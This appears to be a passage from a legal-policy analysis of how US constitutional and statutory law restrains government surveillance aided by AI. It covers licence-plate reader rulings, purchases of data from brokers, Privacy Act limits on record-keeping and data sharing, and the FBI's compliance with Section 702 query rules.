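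One reply is to focus on the tool police use instead of the quantity of data. If the tool gives officers access to a record of everyone's past movements, their first look is a search, however little they take. This is roughly what the Court did in *Chatrie*, and it gives police a clear rule for phone location. The Court therefore relied less on the mosaic theory than it had in *Carpenter*, since Kagan did not need to say how many facts make a mosaic. The uncertainty is now about which databases are comprehensive enough for the rule to apply.

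Cases about automated licence plate readers show how unsettled that is. These roadside cameras photograph passing plates and record the time and place, so police can look up where a car has been. In September, a federal court in California considered two kidnapping investigations in which police had obtained four photographs of a suspect's car from each of two cities. According to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), the court found no search because the photographs could not reveal his complete movements.

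On 1 October a federal judge in Oklahoma reached the opposite result in *United States v. Kyle*, ruling that a warrantless search of license plate reader records violated the Fourth Amendment. A deputy had noticed a car with California plates, looked it up in the records, and found more than 50 sightings over about a month in several states. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, note that nearly every earlier court had upheld such searches. They think a court could rule differently if the records covered a shorter period or came from fewer cameras.

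Other judges have upheld the cameras while expressing doubts. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia agreed with colleagues who had warned that the answer could change as cameras become more numerous and capable. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult." Police would struggle to derive a rule from the number of records in earlier cases. An Ohio ruling excerpted in a legal blog's post, *N.D.Ohio*, compares those numbers, including two images in one case, about two dozen over ten weeks in another, and 106 over four and a half months in a third.

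On 7 December, in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (2026), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected a challenge to a camera network with about 142 million reported plate detections in a single month. They held that the state's use of the network, as the plaintiffs described it, was not an unconstitutional search. The ruling makes an earlier argument by Tokson (2026) look premature. By November, he had argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that the recent cases indicated the cameras were unconstitutional.

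### Is analysing lawfully obtained data a search?

The decisions from *Miller* to *Chatrie* concern how the government gets information. The government already holds the tax, benefit and immigration records in case 3 and the intercepted messages in case 5. The Fourth Amendment will constrain the use of AI in those cases only if the analysis itself can be a search.

On the conventional view, analyzing lawfully obtained data is not a search, so officers who have lawfully obtained a file may reread it, compare it with other files and study it as closely as they like. Wittes's definition of surveillance as the acquisition of material follows the same logic. The rule also has a practical justification, since a detective could hardly ask for a warrant every time she had a new idea about old evidence.

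Some Supreme Court decisions do not fit the conventional answer well. In *Riley v. California* (2014), police could lawfully seize a phone from a man they had arrested, but they needed a warrant to look through its contents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug tests for railway workers, the Court treated chemical analysis of a urine sample as a further invasion of privacy, beyond collecting the sample. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Court allowed police to take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes in order to identify them, but said that testing the samples for a predisposition to disease would raise additional concerns.

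In *Skinner* and *King*, the analysis could reveal facts that nobody could have learned just by having the sample. One could argue the same of a model that infers a person's politics from an immigration interview. The comparison is limited, because an official learns nothing from a blood or urine sample until a laboratory tests it, whereas a caseworker has usually read the interview already. It is more persuasive when the model infers a new and sensitive fact than when it sorts people by something already in their files. The Supreme Court has not extended this reasoning to inferences from ordinary records.

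Scholars have proposed different tests for when examining data counts as a search. Kerr argued in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) that a search of computer data happens when the data, or information about it, is exposed to human observation. On that approach, a model could read every message in a database, and no search would occur until it showed an analyst the results. Emily Berman, in *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017), argued that some queries of databases the government already holds should count as searches in themselves. A federal appeals court took a related view of intelligence databases in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a case about Section 702.

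Justice Gorsuch's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie*, which no other justice joined, may offer the most direct route to treating analysis as a search. He used an old dictionary definition of "search": looking through something to find something. Under that definition, he counted both Google's compelled look through the data and the government's own examination of what Google produced as searches. But the government had obtained the data through the disputed warrant, so he didn't have to say whether reading lawfully obtained data would be a separate search.

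*Kyle* also gives the idea some support. The cameras had recorded the car before any deputy took an interest in it, and the judge found that a deputy's later query was the violation. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, quotes her objection to police cataloguing people's whereabouts and then using the information "for any purpose whenever convenient". But the deputy searched a company's national network, so a court could equally say that his office acquired the records when he ran the query. The case would be a better precedent for AI analysis if the sheriff had already held all the data himself.

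The positions lead to different results when an agency reuses old records. Suppose police get a month of phone locations under a valid warrant in a robbery case, keep them, and two years later ask a model which of the phones' owners went to a protest. If only acquiring data counts as a search, the police have not searched again, but under Gorsuch's definition they have, because they are looking through people's effects again. A defendant could also argue that the judge approved a search for evidence of a robbery, so the later search falls outside the warrant.

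Similarly, in *United States v. Ganias*, Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives in 2003 while investigating his clients, kept the copies, and more than two years later obtained a new warrant to search them for evidence of his own tax offences. An appeals panel ruled for the accountant in 2014. The full court reversed that decision in 2016 because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they were entitled to keep the files. There is even less basis for challenging the reuse of tax and benefit records, because no warrant ever limited their use and any limit has to come from a statute.

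Whether buying resold data is a search is an even harder question. Suppose a weather app sells its users' locations to a broker, who sells them to an agency. Under *Miller*, the users took the risk that the app would pass on their data. Under *Chatrie*, they never truly shared the data with the app, and it isn't obvious why the broker's sale to the agency should change that. However, Kagan was writing about data that police had compelled a company to produce, and agencies treat buying from a willing seller as a different matter. Gorsuch's approach might depend on the app's terms. Google had promised Chatrie to protect his records, but if an app's terms allow it to sell location data, its users have a much weaker property right. Alito would say they never had one, because nobody owns the historical facts about where they have been.

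### Case 1 and the limits of the remedies

Case 1 is the easiest of the five to resolve. Police conduct a search when they compel a company to hand over phone location records, even for only two hours of data, and they generally need a warrant except in an emergency. A developer's ban on mass surveillance adds almost no protection at that stage. It could matter once the police have the records and want to use a model to look for something else in them.

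When police break the rule, the main remedy is suppression, in which a judge excludes the evidence from a criminal trial. In *Kyle*, the judge excluded the methamphetamine that the deputy had found in the car. But the good-faith exception, which dates from *United States v. Leon* (1984), limits this remedy. Prosecutors can generally use evidence that officers obtained in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be invalid. Alito put Chatrie's chances of suppression at "virtually zero". Lopez also expects Chatrie's conviction to stand, as Timothy Carpenter's conviction and 116-year sentence did.

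Lopez sees a deeper problem in relying on criminal trials to define the right. Judges who rule on whether to suppress evidence see only the searches that found something, and they may consider only the defendant's privacy. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police followed nine people's movements for two hours, including trips to homes, a school and a hospital, and learned the names of two people who apparently had nothing to do with the robbery. Those two had no trial at which to object, and Chatrie could not object for them because defendants can't rely on violations of other people's rights. Suppression also doesn't deter an agency that wants a watchlist and doesn't plan to prosecute anyone.

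A federal statute, Section 1983, also lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. But officers can avoid paying damages unless earlier court decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, which is difficult to show when courts disagree as much as they do about plate readers. Congress has passed no equivalent statute for federal officers. The Supreme Court once allowed some suits against them without one, but it has since made new claims of that kind nearly impossible. The threat of damages therefore does little to deter the military and intelligence agencies in cases 2 and 5.

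A plaintiff who wants a court order to stop a programme must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the programme has caused or is about to cause. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a leading case that arose from the Army's surveillance of civil rights and anti-war groups, the Supreme Court held five to four that people could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 because they believed the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Court, again five to four, required them to show that interception was "certainly impending", which they couldn't do because the government kept its targets secret.

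The Illinois plate-reader case shows how this affects analysis in particular. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, the trial judge ruled that the two drivers could challenge the collection of plate data but lacked standing to challenge its retrieval. Drivers can see the cameras they pass, but they usually cannot tell whether an officer has looked them up. Someone whom a model flags from tax records or old messages has even less evidence that it happened. If the only result is extra questioning at an airport, that person may never connect it with the model.

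## Data the government buys, reads in public or already holds

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police got location records by ordering a company to produce them. An agency that wants bulk data can often avoid such an order by buying the data (case 2), reading what people post in public (case 4) or reusing files the government already has (case 3). The Supreme Court has not required a warrant for any of these.

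### From an app to an agency

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways in which a phone's location reaches a data broker. Some brokers pay app developers to add a small piece of code to their apps. The code can send the broker the phone's position, in some cases even when the app is closed. Other brokers take part in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement an app will show. The auction system may send many bidders the phone's advertising ID and coordinates, which they can keep even if they lose. Customs and Border Protection acknowledged in an internal document that some of the location data it bought came from such auctions.

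The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. It doesn't apply to data brokers, which barely existed at the time. As the Brennan Center explains in *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a company barred from selling data to an agency can sell it to a broker, which can then sell it to the agency.

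Agencies rarely announce these purchases, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits and letters to Congress. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data collected from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that, according to Just Security, grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases the data includes people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications. In a letter that Senator Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys records of internet connections, including those that begin and end inside the United States.

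The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Wyden in a 2021 memo that it kept location data from phones in the United States in a separate database, which analysts could search only with special permission. They had received permission five times in two and a half years. That suggests restraint, but a low number of searches will be a weaker sign of it if one request to a model can cover everyone in the database.

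Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access*. They recently signed a $22.8 million contract for Thomson Reuters' CLEAR database and bought real-time phone tracking through brokers such as Pen-Link. In February 2026, the Border Patrol gained access to Clearview AI's facial recognition database, which contains more than 60 billion images scraped from public sources.

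The FBI has changed its practice on buying location data at least once, which required no change in the law. In March 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told senators that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. His successor, Kash Patel, confirmed in early 2026 that it buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech of 16 April in the Congressional Record (2026).

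### Is a purchase a search?

The DIA told Wyden that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data. Other agencies agree, arguing that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, so a broker that gathers location data is not conducting a search. They also argue that the government doesn't search anyone by accepting what a seller willingly hands over. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines from an adult bookshop, and the Supreme Court held that he had neither searched nor seized anything. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, by contrast, the government compelled companies to hand over data. And if any advertiser can buy a record of where someone has been, it is hard to see why that person could reasonably expect privacy from the government alone.

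The main objection is that the wrong person has consented. The bookseller in *Macon* sold his own magazines, whereas a broker sells information about other people. Resch quotes an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, in which police without a warrant pay a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key to a tenant's home. The Court rejected something similar in *Stoner v. California* (1964), where a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room. It held that only the guest could waive the guest's rights.

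The analogy is imperfect, because a tenant normally keeps strangers out, while a broker may already have sold the location data to dozens of companies. But the argument that anyone could buy the data does not cover some of what the intelligence agencies themselves define as commercially available information. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes data "for exclusive government use" that companies supply voluntarily, even at the government's request. If officials direct a company to gather data for them, a court might also treat the company as the government's agent, in which case the Fourth Amendment would apply to the gathering itself.

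Both defenders and challengers of government data purchases can quote *Chatrie*. Near the start of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Kagan wrote that police intrude on a protected interest "when they demand the information", and an agency that buys data doesn't demand it. But in stating the holding, she wrote that police conducted a search when they "acquired" the data, and elsewhere that they did so when they "gained access" to it, both of which a buyer also does. The wording therefore slightly favours the challengers, but it can't settle the matter because all these verbs described the same event, in which police served a warrant on Google.

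Her reasoning helps the challengers more. An agency that buys a year of a city's location data can look back through everyone's movements, just as police could with Google's records. And if users never truly shared their location with an app, it is harder to claim that the app's owner can freely pass it on. The argument is weaker for shopping or browsing records, which the third-party doctrine may still cover.

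Resch found no court that had directly decided the question. One likely reason is that agencies buy data without a warrant and without notifying the people in it, so a defendant may never learn that an investigation began with a purchase. Until a court rules, each agency relies on its own lawyers' interpretation of the law.

### The executive's own rules

Agencies have internal rules on purchased data. The oldest come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about US persons, and it lets them collect publicly available information. The Pentagon's procedures count information as publicly available if the public can subscribe to it or buy it, so records of a person's movements can qualify if they are for sale, even though most people would consider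 them private.

The Pentagon's procedures don't authorise its intelligence staff to collect information about US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" matters because an agency that also wants to protect a military base or look for foreign influence has a second purpose. Patel argues in Just Security that such a purpose is becoming easier to find. The Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and Palestinian non-profits as terrorist organisations, which creates an opening to investigate Americans with even a remote connection to them.

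ODNI issued its framework for commercially available information in 2024. The stricter part applies to "sensitive" data. A dataset counts as sensitive only if an agency obtained it through a commercial transaction and it contains either a substantial volume of personally identifiable information about US persons or more than a trivial amount of especially revealing material. That material includes political opinions, religious beliefs, and activities that show a pattern of life or the exercise of rights such as peaceful assembly.

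Patel criticises the framework for not naming location data as sensitive and for letting each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume. The first criticism is a little too strong. Agencies must treat a phone's location over an extended period as personally identifiable if they can link it to a specific person, and a list of who attended protests would reveal peaceful assembly. The data in case 2 should therefore qualify as sensitive.

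An agency can still buy data that qualifies as sensitive, but it must assess its legal authority, the value of the data and the risks to privacy, and its head or a suitably senior delegate must approve the purchase. It must then choose at least one extra safeguard. The most demanding option is to require written justification and a senior official's approval before any search likely to return a lot of information about US persons. But another option is "additional protective measures or training", so an agency could apparently meet this requirement by training its staff. It may postpone most of the advance steps in an emergency. It can also skip the requirements for sensitive data if it uses the data only for research and development, notifies ODNI and has a review board oversee the work.

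Another of the framework's principles bars agencies from using commercial data to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" that person's exercise of constitutional rights. Here too, an agency can act if it has a second reason, and putting a name on a list may not count as adverse action.

The framework covers only the intelligence community, which includes the DIA. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, is not on the framework's distribution list. ODNI still lists the framework among its current *Policies* and notes that all intelligence community policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

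The executive branch also briefly had rules on what AI could do with such data. The framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum prohibited national security agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. The prohibition had the familiar qualifier "solely", and Patel considers the safeguards as a whole too discretionary and too dependent on internal oversight, but it dealt directly with the conduct in case 2. President Trump rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

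NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, so it does not restrict lawful purchases of data. Its privacy provisions refer to "American citizens", which, unlike "US persons", excludes permanent residents. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

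The memorandum is much more specific about AI companies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which military missions depend, or degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. A developer that cut off a military customer for breaking a surveillance ban could therefore violate the government's policy.

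In a memorandum, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget and a committee on national security systems 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether they issued the policy. The memorandum does not require them to publish it.

In case 2, the constitutional question is unsettled, and the executive's rules mostly leave the decision to the agency that wants the data. The clearest legal obstacle is a little-known provision of the Privacy Act, which also applies to public posts.

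### Reading public posts

Case 4 raises an easier Fourth Amendment question. The Court said in *Katz* that the amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, which includes posts on an open forum. One could argue that when a model infers a person's party from years of posts about sport, it reveals something the person never exposed. But that argument relies on the mosaic theory, which was most persuasive in *Carpenter* because people hardly choose to create phone location records. That reason doesn't apply to forum posts, which people choose to write.

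The First Amendment matters mainly when officials act on what they read. After *Laird v. Tatum*, people who merely fear that the government is monitoring their speech usually struggle to get a court to hear their case. They have a much better claim if the government punishes them for their views.

In September 2025, in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Trial testimony showed that Homeland Security had moved analysts from other work to examine more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on no more than a few hundred people, but a language model could draft one for every name.

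Officials already screen social media on a large scale, particularly foreigners' accounts. Since 2019 the State Department has asked nearly all visa applicants for their account names, and in June 2025 it told student applicants to make their profiles public. In August 2025 the immigration service announced that it would weigh "anti-American" views when deciding applications for benefits such as residence. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. In October 2025 three labour unions sued over what they described as automated surveillance of their members' opinions. Officials can search Americans' posts too. According to Resch, the FBI contracted in 2022 for thousands of licences for Babel Street, a tool for searching social media and other open sources.

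The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens or permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises the record or it is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. Agencies can exempt their databases from much of the act, but not from this rule. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about an anti-war website's editors because keeping it no longer served an authorised law enforcement activity.

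A list of people who attended protests fits this provision well, so the provision is a serious objection to case 2, especially as the military has little law enforcement authority inside the country. However, courts have sometimes read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include national security work. Whether the provision covers case 4 is less certain. If a model labels someone a likely Democrat because of posts about Taylor Swift, the label records a guess about that person's beliefs, which may or may not describe how the person exercises a right. The provision does not protect foreign visa holders, whom the government screens most closely.

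Enforcement is weak even when the Privacy Act applies. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that people can't recover damages from the government for mental or emotional distress under the act. They must show financial loss and that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Someone on a secret list of protesters may have lost no money, and so couldn't recover damages.

### Merging government records

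The Privacy Act also governs transfers between agencies, the issue in case 3. In principle, an agency may not disclose a person's record to another agency without that person's written consent. The act has a dozen or so exceptions, of which these matter most for AI analysis:

- Employees of the agency that holds a record may use it if they need it for their duties. Homeland Security treats itself as one agency for this purpose, so its immigration service can pass files to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.
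- An agency may disclose records for a "routine use", meaning a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them. The agency writes its own list of routine uses and publishes it.
- The head of another agency may request particular records in writing for a law enforcement activity.

Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Before agencies compare databases to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover payments, they need a written agreement and approval from an internal board. They must also verify a match and normally give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off a benefit. These safeguards would suit AI systems that flag people, but whether they apply depends on the purpose of the comparison. They generally don't apply when an agency uses a model to merge the same files and look for people to deport or investigate.

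Tax records have stronger protection. After President Nixon tried to use them against his opponents, Congress made them confidential in 1976, with narrow exceptions and criminal penalties for officials who disclose them unlawfully. Taxpayers can also claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving a loss.

In March 2025 Trump ordered agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data and to let it be consolidated across agencies. The resulting lawsuits have had mixed outcomes, largely because different statutes protect different records.

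In the Social Security case, a federal judge in Maryland barred members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, from seeing most personal records. The Supreme Court lifted that order in June 2025 while the case continued. The trial court learned from the Justice Department only the following January, months into the lawsuit, that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server the Social Security Administration had not approved. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared.

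Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people in the summer of 2025 and received roughly 47,000. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked further sharing under that policy because it probably violated the tax code, which requires a request to include specific information about each person. In February 2026 an appeals court in a separate case declined to stop the sharing because it read the code as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations. The two rulings are compatible if officials may share an address but must properly justify each request. That requirement would make it hard to obtain a whole population's tax files.

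Data from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had less protection. In August 2025, a California judge stopped Homeland Security from using Medicaid data from the states that had sued for immigration enforcement. In December, he allowed the department to obtain basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

The agency in case 3 would therefore have the most difficulty with the tax records and the least with immigration files on foreigners. Once it has lawfully merged the data, the law places far fewer limits on what a model may infer from it. The Privacy Act does require records that an agency uses to make decisions about people to be accurate enough to treat them fairly. A list on which most of the flags are wrong would be unlikely to meet that requirement, but law enforcement agencies can exempt their systems from it.

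### The bills on data brokers

Congress could restrict the government's data purchases by law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would prohibit federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up. Its supporters have since put it into larger bills, including the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced on 12 March. It is also in a House bill from the same month, which BillTrack50 lists as the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

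In *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the Senate bill would limit government surveillance without restricting AI, by closing legal gaps that predate AI. That is true of case 2, but a ban on buying data would do little in cases 3 and 4, where the agency can get the data it needs without buying it.

The reformers' best chance has been to attach the ban to a renewal of Section 702, because the administration badly wants the renewal. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* reports that in June a bipartisan Senate majority refused to begin debating a renewal without meaningful reform. After the November elections, supporters of the programme proposed renewing it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce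 "a very different 702", according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Groups led by Demand Progress urged congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

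## Section 702 and what its overseers found

Section 702 of FISA has much more supervision than the agencies' purchases of data, which almost nobody outside the agencies checks. A court approves its rules every year, Justice Department lawyers audit its use, and an inspector general and an oversight board have studied it. Its record is probably the best evidence of how well a written rule restrains a secretive agency when people with real access check compliance.

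### How the programme works

FISA ordinarily requires the government to show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removes that step for foreigners abroad. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA Court a certification. It describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, which currently concern foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. With it come rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and running queries.
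2. The court checks those rules, and the agencies' record of following earlier ones, against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Its approval lasts up to a year.
3. Analysts choose targets without asking the court about each one. A target must be a non-US person whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have relevant intelligence.
4. The government orders US phone and internet companies to hand over communications linked to the target's phone numbers or email addresses.
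5. The agencies store what they receive and can query it later.

Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. Some of them communicate with people in the United States, so the agencies also obtain Americans' messages, which is called incidental collection. Minimization rules limit how agencies keep and share this material. In intelligence reports, for example, they generally replace an American's name with "a named U.S. person". But the stored messages still contain the name, and staff at the NSA, the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI can search them. The FBI receives Section 702 data only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 that was roughly 10,600 targets, or about 3% of the total.

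A US-person query is a search of this material for a particular American, typically by name, phone number or email address. Whoever runs it must be seeking foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving much else. Officials call a query a basic analytic step because it collects nothing new. Critics call it a "backdoor search" because it can retrieve the private messages of someone the government could not have wiretapped without a court order.

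The programme's design limits what an analyst could learn in case 5. Agencies may not target anyone in the United States or knowingly collect messages sent entirely within the country. The analyst would therefore find only protest organisers who had been in touch with a foreign target or been mentioned by one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) repeats the board's 2014 view that the programme would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". FBI staff have nonetheless used the programme to search for protesters.

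### How the FBI broke the query rules

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers audit FBI queries, found no significant problems until about 2016. The division then began finding more and more queries that broke the rules, often because agents had misunderstood the standard.

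Two features of the FBI's software made this worse. Searches included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. A "batch job" tool also let users search a long list of names with one justification, so a single bad decision could produce many violations.

In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's query procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Unlike the other three agencies that ran such queries, the FBI did not make staff write down why they expected a query about an American to find foreign intelligence, which left auditors with little to check. The FBI added the requirement in 2019 but let users pick a reason from a menu, and the court later doubted that this produced a real statement of facts.

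The violations continued in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff searched for people arrested in connection with the summer 2020 protests, people suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. The rules allowed searches for foreign intelligence and, at the time, for evidence of a crime, but staff had no specific facts to suggest that these searches would find either.

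By September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". Since 2018 the statute had required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI had never sought one, although the Justice Department had reported multiple violations of the requirement. The department also reported that over three months the FBI had run no searches about Americans only to find evidence of a crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

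Throughout this period the court kept renewing the programme while pressing for changes. It does sometimes refuse applications. In February 2025 it rejected the first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.

The most effective change seems to have been to the FBI's software. In mid-2021, on orders from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI set it to leave out Section 702 data unless the user asked for that data. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries. In the year to November 2022, it ran 86% fewer US-person queries than it had two years earlier. The court's criticism contributed to the drop, but new training and written justifications had achieved much less on their own.

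### The 2024 reforms and the evidence that they work

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in April 2024, made many of the FBI's own fixes law and added others. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve a US-person query in advance, unless the query could help prevent death or serious injury. The Justice Department must audit every US-person query within 180 days. The FBI may no longer search purely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. Its deputy director must approve queries about elected officials, candidates, political organisations and journalists, and no political appointee may take part in the decision.

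That last safeguard depends on who counts as a political appointee. The FBI told the inspector general that only its director counts as one. Dan Bongino, a political commentator who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the bureau classes his post as a career position. The inspector general found no breach of the rule. Bongino declined to be interviewed.

For case 5, the reforms mean that an FBI analyst who wanted to search for a named protest organiser would need both a lawyer's approval and facts pointing to foreign intelligence. If the organiser were prominent in a political organisation, the deputy director would have to approve as well. (A request that names nobody raises the separate question of what counts as a query.)

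The early results were good. The National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 US-person queries that the FBI ran in the year after the act and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of those 127, 68 failed the basic standard, 37 of them because of typing errors. In 18 cases the user had too few facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations involved missing approvals, many of them in the first two months of the new requirement.

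The auditors also checked for queries about Americans that staff had wrongly labelled as foreign, because the full audit could miss them. They found 66 among about 11,000 queries, or 0.6%. In 2021 staff had mislabelled more than 60,000.

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches about Americans on a wide scale. However, the office relied on the division's judgments and did not review individual queries. It also warned that one year was too short to show lasting improvement. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau eliminated the position of audit office head. The act required the Justice Department's audits only until 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended continuing them, and the FBI said it would keep working with the division to review every US-person query.

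The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch, published a similarly favourable staff report on 2 April 2026. Its staff reported that 98.5% of the FBI's US-person queries between April and November 2024 had followed the rules, and that the NSA and FBI had complied with the rules for choosing foreign targets at least 99.8% of the time from 2021 to 2024. The staff also made a strong case for the programme's value. They reported that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA, and that queries about Americans had helped avert threats to life and critical infrastructure.

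By the time the staff finished the report, Beth Williams was the board's only remaining member. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so no quorum voted on the report. In 2023, when the board was full, a majority recommended requiring FISA Court approval for each US-person query, and Williams dissented.

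This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgments, but not its compliance figures, which match those the inspector general obtained from the Justice Department. One judgment is that FBI staff may now run too few queries and miss threats as a result. The inspector general heard the same worry, including talk of "FISA jail" for people who made mistakes. But none of the interviewed staff who ran queries said they were reluctant to do so themselves.

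### The filtering tools

Neither compliance rate covers searches that the FBI failed to record. The FBI's main database had a filter that let users open a foreign target's communications, choose from a list of the other participants and read that person's messages. Choosing an American had much the same effect as running a US-person query, but the system didn't require a justification or approval, and it kept no record for auditors to examine.

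The National Security Division learned of the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the database and have sometimes discovered such features by watching FBI staff use it. They told the FISA Court about it, concluded that using the filter counted as a query, and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. The FBI later changed the filter to log each use as a query and turned it back on.

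There is disagreement about how serious this was. The division thought most uses would have met the standard, because the filter only narrowed a search the user had already made. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, takes a similarly relaxed view and describes the filter as a drop-down menu that nobody originally saw as running a separate query. That may well explain why the FBI did not record its use. But an agent with good reason to read a foreign suspect's messages may have no reason to single out an American who wrote to the suspect, and the rules on US-person queries exist to control that singling out.

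The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the missing records make it impossible to know what abuses occurred. The missing records also weaken the favourable statistics. The oversight board's 98.5% covers only months before the FBI switched off the filter, and the inspector general's 98.6% mostly covers the same period.

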